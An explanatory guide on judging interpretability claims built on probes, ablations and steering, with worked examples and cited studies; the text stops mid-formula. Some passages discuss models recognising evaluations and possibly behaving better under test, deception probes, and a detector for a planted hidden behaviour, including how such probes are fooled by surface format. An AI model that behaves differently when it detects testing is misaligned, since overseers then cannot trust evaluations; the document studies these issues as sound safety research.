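# How to evaluate interpretability reports that make several claims from one result

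## What is a bundled interpretability claim?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers design a language model's training procedure, but the training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the goal as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or to do something else useful, such as control the network.

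A *bundled report* is a study that presents several logically separate claims as one result. Such reports are common in interpretability research. For example, a researcher trains a small classifier on a model's internal numbers and finds that it can tell polite requests from rude ones 95% of the time. The researcher then writes that the model represents politeness, that the representation is in a certain place, and that the model acts on it. These are three claims, and the experiment tested only one of them. Bundling need not be dishonest, and every claim in a bundle may be true, but the reader cannot tell which ones the experiment supports.

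### The inside of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector the network computes at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*.

Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum for a standard layer, leaving aside some rescaling, in a form that for layer 12 comes to:

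h₁₂ = h₁₁ + attention₁₂ + MLP₁₂

The running total h is the *residual stream*. At layer 12, it equals the vector that entered the network plus everything the layers have added since. Because h is a sum, researchers can subtract a single component's contribution, and anything added at layer 3 is still in h at layer 12 unless a later component cancels it.

The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel. For each token position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions in the text, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies a nonlinear transformation to the vector at each position separately.

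### The basic tools

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's values, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. The weights form a direction in activation space, which is usually what people mean by "a direction for" a property. If the probe succeeds, the property is *decodable*. Probing doesn't change the model's computation, so a probe can succeed on information that no later layer uses.

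**Ablation** removes a component's contribution. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, an average, or its output on another input, and measures how much the behaviour deteriorates.

**Activation patching** uses two runs of the model, say on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher copies an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run and measures how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". The effect is the difference in a chosen score between the normal and patched Eiffel Tower runs.

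**Steering** adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to an activation while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αv. Researchers often compute v by subtracting one average activation from another. For refusal, they take the average over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. Adding the difference pushes the model towards refusing.

A **circuit** is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences, so after A B C A B it predicts C. One attention head copies information about each token into the next position, so C's position contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses this information to locate C and raises the probability of C as the next token. To test a circuit, researchers disable everything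 outside it and measure how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour. They call this closeness *faithfulness*.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once, but it doesn't take into account what the features mean. People or other models label each feature afterwards, based on the texts on which it is most active.

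### One sentence, seven claims

Here is an invented sentence of the kind that might appear in an abstract:

> *Invented example:* "Layer 12 holds a direction for whether the user is a child, and the model uses it to soften its answers."

Suppose the evidence is a linear probe on layer 12 with 95% accuracy, also invented. The sentence contains at least seven claims.

| Claim | What it means in the example | Evidence it needs |
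|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can tell from layer-12 activations whether the user is a child | Accuracy on new conversations, compared with a probe on random labels and a classifier that sees only the words |
| Used | Changing the direction changes how soft the answers are | An intervention on the direction, compared with equally large changes along other directions |
| Located here | Layer 12 matters in particular, and is not one of many layers the information passes through | The same probe and the same intervention at other layers and positions |
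| Correctly named | The direction tracks childhood, and not short sentences, bad spelling or talk of homework | Conversations that separate these, such as an adult who writes simply |
| Complete | The direction accounts for the softening, and not for a small part of it | A measure of how much softening remains after its removal |
| Unique | No other direction or set of components fits the evidence equally well | A search for rivals, with the same tests applied to each |
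| General | The account holds beyond the prompts in the study | Repeats with other topics, wordings and languages, and with other models if the claim extends to them |

A similar real case is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The youngest age class was "Child (< 13)". The probes were right 94 to 98% of the time when applied after a prompt that asked the model about the user. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user.

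Two years later, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared those numbers with a classifier that used only weighted counts of words and short letter sequences, with no language model. Accuracy was 0.98 for both the classifier and the probe on age, 0.92 for the classifier and 0.94 for the probe on gender, 0.97 and 0.96 on education, and 0.96 and 0.97 on socioeconomic status. The attributes are decodable, but activations that merely preserved the wording would give much the same accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the accuracies cannot establish a user model, but this does not show that the model lacks one. Testing for one would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the user's attributes. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes to steer the model. Steering tests whether the model uses the information, so its results need to be weighed separately and would not make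 the accuracies any more informative.

The name given to a direction is as open to challenge as the claim that the direction exists. In *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a label depends on which examples the researcher chose to contrast. If the honest examples in a dataset are also the formal ones, the data fit "honesty" and "formality" equally well. In the invented case, a researcher who compared only children's chats about homework with adults' chats about mortgages might have found a direction for homework.

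Completeness and uniqueness are separate claims, and one can be true without the other. A direction could account for all of the softening even though another direction does so equally well, or it could have no equal and account for only a third. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it. They also estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance, leaving the rest to components that the circuit diagram omits.

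### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs, and Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability.

An *association* claim is a claim that two things are statistically related. In the invented example, it is the claim that the direction's value is higher in conversations with children. Such claims concern P(y | h), the probability of output y given an observed activation h. Probes provide evidence of association.

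*Intervention* tests what happens when a researcher changes an activation, such as whether increasing it along a particular direction makes answers softer. This concerns P(y | do(h = h′)), where "do" means that the researcher set the activation to h′ instead of waiting for it to occur. Ablation, patching and steering are interventions.

*Counterfactual* questions concern one past case. For example, if a ten-year-old asked how vaccines work and got a gentle answer, a counterfactual question is whether that answer would have been blunter if the direction had been at its adult value.

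Evidence on one rung does not support a claim on the next, because situations that differ on the higher rung can produce identical evidence on the lower one. Suppose an early layer of a network detects simple vocabulary, which increases activation along the direction at layer 12 and, by a separate route, softens the answer's tone. In a second network, activation along the direction causes the softer tone. In both networks, the activation and the soft tone rise and fall together and the probe scores 95%, so more probe data cannot distinguish them. Changing the activation along the direction can, because the tone shifts only in the second network.

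The step from intervention to counterfactual fails for a different reason, which is that averages don't determine how individual answers would have changed. Suppose a report says only that 80% of answers are soft when researchers set the direction to "child" and 50% are soft when they set it to "adult". Among the answers that were soft under "child", the share that would have been blunt under "adult" could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

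A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, which isn't possible with a patient in a drug trial. But the rerun shows only what the network outputs on that prompt when that activation is overwritten. People usually care about a wider question, such as what the model would have written if it had taken the user for an adult. Other activations might then have differed too, and the rerun leaves them at the values they had when the model took the user for a child. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that a counterfactual claim needs a model of what stays fixed and what changes along with the intervention, which ordinary patching lacks. They regard most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability as interventional results described in counterfactual terms.

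Stronger causal evidence does not settle every claim in the table. An intervention can establish that the layer-12 direction affects the tone without settling whether "child" is the right name for that direction, or whether a direction at layer 9 would have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate gap, where the evidence is of the right kind but fits more than one explanation.

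### The arithmetic of a bundle

Take five claims, each of them 80% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A bundle of claims can be unlikely to be true as a whole even when each claim is believable. If five independent claims are each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 33%. With seven such claims, it drops to 21%. For a bundle of seven to be 80% likely, each claim has to be about 97% likely.

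Claims about one experiment are rarely independent. If five claims are each 80% likely and we don't assume independence, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It cannot exceed 80% because all five can't be true more often than any one of them is. It can be zero because each claim has a 20% chance of being false, and if no two are ever false together, those chances add up to 100%, so one claim is always false. In general, the probability that n claims are all true is at most the smallest of their probabilities, and at least their sum minus (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative. The range narrows quickly as the claims become more likely. Five claims that are each 95% likely have at least a 75% chance of all being true, however they depend on each other, and a 77% chance if they are independent.

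In practice, some claims in a bundle imply others, which makes the bundle more probable than it would be if the claims were independent. For example, a model can hardly use information at layer 12 that is absent from layer 12, so use implies presence. If use is 50% likely and presence is 80% likely, both hold with probability 50%, compared with 40% under independence. But a bundle is never more probable than its least probable claim, so further evidence for the most probable one usually adds little. If a better probe raised the probability of presence from 80% to 99% and left use at 50%, the bundle would still be 50% likely.

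### Why reports bundle, and who relies on them

Vocabulary is part of the cause. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of published claims with the methods behind them, and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Their scheme classes "encodes", "represents" and "computes" as counterfactual-level words, along with "the circuit", since "the" suggests that there is only one. Yet their checklist for authors pairs "X encodes Y" with mere association, and Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the things a probe can properly establish. If specialists use "encodes" both ways, sometimes within one paper, a reader can't tell from the word alone which claim is meant.

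Strong wording such as "the model encodes the user's age" seems to be mostly a habit of the field. It takes less room in an abstract than a sentence about held-out accuracy at one layer of one model, but space cannot be the main reason for it, because Joshi and colleagues found it about as often in the body of papers, where there is room to qualify.

Interpretability tools encourage bundling because each tends to produce one headline number, such as a probe's accuracy, the share of behaviour a circuit recovers, or a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. When that number appears next to a sentence with seven claims, it seems to support all seven. Barez and colleagues instead propose five separate scores, which would measure whether importance scores match the real effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the finding survives a change of random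 seed or wording, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation. They also complain that studies pick favourable examples and leave out simple baselines, and that current practice rewards persuasiveness more than faithfulness.

How much bundling matters depends on what someone wants to do with the result, because different uses rely on different claims. The field's goals, according to Sharkey and colleagues, include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internal mechanisms and predicting their behaviour in new situations. A company that wants to detect child users needs decodability and generality, but the model doesn't have to use the direction. Barez and colleagues describe a similar detector, which MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model with a planted hidden behaviour. It separated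 triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, without any explanation of the mechanism. An engineer who wants to switch off the softening needs the model to use the direction, and also needs completeness, or some of the softening will remain. An auditor certifying that a model no longer treats users differently by age has the hardest job, because removing one direction proves little if another carries the same information.

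Such people often know a study only by its abstract. Joshi and colleagues worry especially about policy-makers who cite interpretability papers without knowing the field's conventions, and who have no reason to suspect that "encodes" may mean only that a probe could predict a property from the model's activations.

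## Does the probe show that the information is there?

When a report makes several claims from one probe result, the weakest is usually that a property is decodable. Even this claim needs controls, because a probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with how the network represents the property.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves the activation h at a chosen layer and token position for each of them. The researcher then fits a classifier to the pairs of activations and labels. For a linear probe, the formula is

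p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where training adjusts the numbers in W and b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. An MLP probe puts one or more nonlinear layers between the activation and the answer, so it can learn more complicated rules. In both cases the researcher reports accuracy on texts that the probe did not see in training.

High accuracy can be misleading. The probe may have learned to do the task itself instead of reading out an answer already present in the activations. It may also rely on a surface feature of the text, such as length or layout, that correlates with the label.

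### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that learn the task themselves in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to do part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. An activation usually identifies the word it belongs to, so a probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then score well even if the network had learned nothing about grammar.

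To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang made up a second task with random labels. For every *word type* (every distinct word in the vocabulary) they drew one of 45 tags at random, and they gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. They drew common tags more often than rare ones, to match the real data. Grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to identify the word and remember its tag, and on words that were not in the training set it can only guess. They then defined

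selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probes were 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but they were also far more accurate on the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 restored much of the selectivity, which is the gap between those two accuracies, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to keep probes simple, mostly did not make the MLPs more selective. On a harder task,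 finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones.

The more accurate of two probes can be the less selective one, as an invented example shows. The test set has 1,000 words, half of them nouns and half verbs. The training set contained 900 of these words, and the other 100 are new.

Probe A has memorised a tag for every training word. It gets 855 of the 900 familiar words right, missing 45 because words like "love" can be either a noun or a verb. It also guesses 50 of the 100 new words correctly, so its accuracy is 90.5%. On the control task, each word has one fixed tag, so the probe gets all 900 familiar words and 50 of the new ones right, an accuracy of 95%. Its selectivity is 90.5 − 95 = −4.5 points.

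Probe B uses a direction in the activations that separates nouns from verbs, and it is right 90% of the time on both familiar and new words. It can't memorise anything, so it scores 50% on the control task, and its selectivity is 90 − 50 = 40 points. Probe A is half a point more accurate overall, but it gets only 50 of the 100 new words right, while B gets 90. So only B's score is evidence that the network separates nouns from verbs.

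Selectivity can also change a claim about location. Linear part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer because it is closer to the input. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, and it would be a mistake to conclude that part of speech is located there.

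This also means that control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar criticism. It tested a prompt-based probe that got 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain the information a random task needs. Random tags depend on word identity, which activations do contain.

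Most current probes target properties of a whole prompt or answer, so there may be no word types to assign random labels to, and the researcher has to ask what else the probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating the position. One control gave every position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position couldn't help tell them apart. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random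 negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

In small networks, a control can clearly rule out memorisation as the explanation for a probe's accuracy. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes read parity (whether a running count is odd or even) with at least 99.97% accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that avoids this search by counting the effort needed to reach a given accuracy.

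They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the activations. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she can't predict them, each one takes log₂ K bits. If she and Bob share a probe, she can use its predictions to compress the message. A label to which the probe gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits, so labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly take few bits.

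Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, and sending him its weights would be expensive. In the *online code*, they train identical probes as they go. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without compression. They both train a probe on this block, and she uses it to compress the second block. Then they retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

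where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, yᵢ₊₁ is the next block of labels, xᵢ₊₁ is the matching block of activations, and the sum runs from the first block to the second-last. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled at each step.

Suppose we split 1,000 yes-or-no labels into two blocks, of 100 and 900. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. If 100 examples are enough for a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the remaining labels take 0.152 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If the probe learns nothing useful from the first 100 examples and gives every label a probability of 0.5, the total is 1,000 bits. A probe that needs 50,000 examples to become accurate has a long code even if it ends up as accurate as a probe that needed 100.

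Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP probe. At layer 0, where ELMo's vectors do not yet depend on the rest of the sentence, the probe got 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors represent random tags better than real ones. But the code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones, because it takes many more examples to memorise an arbitrary list. At layer 1, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. They also tried ten probe settings at layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

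Description length is a better measure than accuracy, but it still depends on the kind of probe and the training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on. Voita and Titov also tested a code that directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results. That count depends on prior assumptions about the weights, and *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) points out that a researcher can always pick assumptions that make a favoured probe look simple.

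### Isn't the information always there?

There is an objection to this whole line of research. A network computes its activations from the text, and computation can't add information about the text that wasn't in it already. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this in terms of mutual information. For a label T and an activation R,

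I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the activation and can make perfect use of it. For a sentence S and any function f, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality says that

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A network's activations are a function of the input sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add the mild assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its activations, so they can't contain less information either. Under this assumption, we know before training a probe that the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

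On this view, it is a mistake to prefer simple probes. A probe's average loss never falls below H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of the mutual information, however complicated it is. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words too. They think the random-tag task is too unlike language, because it gives "love" the same tag in every sentence, so a lookup table can solve it.

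Their own experiment, however, shows that the theorem is a poor guide to what real probes extract. They compared BERT, a model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's. But in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted slightly less information about part of speech from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data and conclude that researchers should study *ease of extraction* instead, but they don't define it.

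For comparison, an encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, for anyone with unlimited time and examples. It's still reasonable to say that decrypting the letter makes it more informative to its reader. Most replies to the objection try to make that idea precise.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original question by splitting up the probe's loss:

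loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A loss can therefore be low because the activation is informative or because the probe has learned the task well, the two explanations that Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate. Zhu and Rudzicz also show that the random-label control has nearly the same sources of error as the control that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which strips information out of the activation. Their experiments are less convincing. They report that the two criteria "highly agree" across more than 10,000 probe settings, but the rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16. They defend this by arguing that switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gives correlations about as low, which seems more like a reason to worry about both criteria.

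Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), two of the people who had raised the objection, gave a better answer in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing N examples. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this learner, so processing can increase or decrease the amount it extracts. With very little training data, probes overfit BERT's large vectors so badly that ignoring the vectors would have been better. As N grows, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner's family of probes includes the true relationship between activations and labels. Otherwise, it approaches *V-information*, the reduction in uncertainty that the best probe in a fixed family V can achieve.

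Choosing the simplest probe can still give misleading results. *Pareto Probing* found that if simplicity is all that matters, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging is a one-hot code. This is a vector with a 1 in the slot for the word and 0 everywhere else, so it contains no grammar. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes, because a single probe can make almost any representation look good.

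The objection is right that the claim "the information is there", taken literally, is close to trivial for any property that a reader could work out from the text. A probing study can instead show how easily a given kind of probe extracts the property, and how many examples that takes.

### Surface cues

Control tasks and code lengths cannot detect a probe that relies on the wrong feature. If the children in a dataset write shorter messages than the adults, a probe that only measures message length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. It will have high selectivity and a short code length.

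One remedy is to train a classifier on the input alone. *How High Is 0.6?* used a word-count classifier, which matched probes for users' age and education almost exactly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which studied whether models can tell that someone is testing them, compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. The baseline has to be crude, because a strong enough text classifier could match almost any probe, for the reason that Pimentel and colleagues gave, and the match wouldn't show that the probe was relying on anything superficial.

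If a suspected cue is a number, a researcher can remove its statistical effect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) did this with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its output. The deception probes' scores had a correlation with entropy of up to 0.454 in absolute value, but removing the effect lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. This is good evidence against entropy as a confounder, but it doesn't rule out confounders that nobody measured.

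*Counterbalancing* builds the control into the data. Suppose a probe is meant to detect false statements. The researcher writes two prompts, "It is raining" and "It is dry", and pairs each with both of these sentences as answers. The answer "It is raining" is then true after the first prompt and false after the second. Each prompt and each answer appears equally often with both labels, so neither can predict the label by itself. In a same-answer set, which uses part of this design, the researcher compares activations only where the model's answers are identical word for word. In a same-format set, the researcher compares them only where the layout is identical.

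Matched prompts have to control for the surface cues a probe is likely to pick up. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presented a task as a user's request and the other as an evaluation, for example by mentioning a benchmark or a test. The matching rules out length and topic, but a probe that only detects words like "benchmark" or "test" could still separate the pairs.

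Lie detectors have a similar problem, because researchers often produce the lies by telling the model to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, some from the normal assistant and others from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The false answers all come from the characters, so the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) reveals the label. They therefore also placed both the true and the false answers after the character's system prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested did badly at identifying the false answers, particularly with the shared prompt.

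To find out why, they made three datasets in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model gets a sum and an instruction to use square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. The other datasets made false answers more probable than true ones, or gave the model a character who privately believed something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe that passed all three, but they designed both the probe and the tests, so it still needs testing on confounders chosen by someone else. They also define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the normal assistant would say. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails by that definition, but someone studying role-play might want such a probe.

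### A probe for being tested

The clearest example of a probe tracking format comes from research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognises tests might behave better during them. Researchers had trained linear probes to separate benchmark questions, which often have four lettered options, from free-form user chats. They took the probes' accuracy as evidence that models recognise tests, but the probes could have separated the two by format alone.

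Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two things separately. She took questions from three standard benchmarks and real user requests, and matched the lengths, since the typical benchmark question was originally more than twice as long. She then had another language model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions. For evaluation prompts in a casual format, she used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark. The probes read the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is how often they labelled each kind of prompt "evaluation" at layer 24:

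| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and chats (%) | Probe trained on all four kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Dialogue openings from a benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe relied almost entirely on the layout of the template, not the style of the writing. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing the layout had practically no effect. Results at other layers were similar.

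The experiment shows that the usual accuracy figure can't distinguish awareness of tests from sensitivity to layout. It doesn't show that the model is unaware of tests, and Devbunova doesn't claim that it is. The 94.5% counts as an error only because the rewritten prompts started out as user requests, and the model has no information about where they came from. It would be reasonable for a model to treat a four-option question as a test, and not to treat the opening line of a dialogue as one, since that line contains little to suggest a test.

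The second probe's success calls for similar caution. It was trained on all four kinds of prompt and tested on examples from the same sources, so it could have reached 100% on the dialogue openings by learning that dataset's style. A later paper, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), found that a probe with an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark fell below chance on ordinary chats, which is consistent with a probe learning features of its dataset. The earlier study also covers one model and only linear probes.

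### What a well-controlled probe supports

A probe that passes these controls supports the claim that this kind of probe, trained on this many examples, can read the property at this layer and position, on data like this. In the invented case of the model that recognises children, a supportable claim would be "A linear probe trained on 2,000 English conversations identified child users from layer-12 activations with 85% accuracy, against 55% for word counts, when adults and children wrote in the same style." This is longer than "layer 12 holds a direction for whether the user is a child", but a reader can check every part of it.

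A failed probe supports even less than a successful one. If a linear probe scores at chance, the model may still represent the property, because a nonlinear probe or more training data might find it. A successful probe doesn't show whether later layers use the information. Testing that requires removing the information and checking whether the model's answers change.

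## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Imagine a small network whose activation contains three numbers, a, b and c, each randomly 0 or 1. The network outputs "yes" when a and b are equal, and its later layers multiply c by zero. A probe can read c perfectly, but changing c never changes the output.

A probe can also miss something that the output depends on. Suppose a linear probe is trained on the same activation to predict whether a and b are equal. The equal pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), average (0.5, 0.5), and so do the unequal pairs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The probe therefore finds no useful direction and performs at chance. Yet setting a to zero in every run would reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

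In real networks, a probe may read information that the model no longer uses, because information that an early layer needed can remain in the residual stream many layers later. A probe may also miss a component that contributes to the answer. If the component holds only part of what the model needs to produce the answer, a probe that looks for the full answer will find little there.

### Amnesic probing

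Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts words from the rest of the sentence. They removed six properties, one at a time, using a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe used. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing h with h − (w · h)w.
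3. Train a new probe on what is left, because the property may also be readable from other directions.
4. Repeat until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy.

Deleting hundreds of directions would damage almost any model, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One deletes the same number of random directions. The other gives the correct labels back to the model after the deletion and retrains the output layer. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. If accuracy recovers after the retraining, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

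| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) | After restoring the labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
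| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. A probe finds the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but deleting this information made BERT very slightly more accurate. By contrast, deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by less than 5.

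Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but their control gives this little support. Deleting the relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, while deleting 738 random directions lowered it by 82. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so either deletion leaves very little. The recovery after restoring the labels isn't conclusive either, because some of it comes from adding labels and retraining, which raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when the activations were undamaged.

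BERT was right 94% of the time in these runs because it could see the word it had to predict. BERT learned its task with that word hidden, and when Elazar and colleagues hid it here too, accuracy before deletion was about 57%. Deleting part-of-speech information still lowered accuracy by 24 points, against 2 for random deletion. But deleting information about where phrases start and end now lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletion. For grammatical relations, the real and random deletions gave the same accuracy, 4.67%. Whether BERT "uses" phrase boundaries therefore depends on whether the word it must predict is hidden.

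The kind of mistake BERT made is better evidence that it uses part-of-speech information than the drop in accuracy is. With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. General damage could lower accuracy, but it wouldn't so readily explain why BERT predicted the wrong kind of word so much more often.

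Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing the property harmed the model's performance. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that the model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read accurately.

### A smaller cut

INLP deletes far more than it needs to. For 12 tags, it took out a third of BERT's dimensions. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that does the job in one step. They proved that a linear probe can do no better than ignoring the activation exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. "Better" here means a lower loss, for cross-entropy and other convex losses. To remove a property from a linear probe's reach, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal. The formula is

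r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

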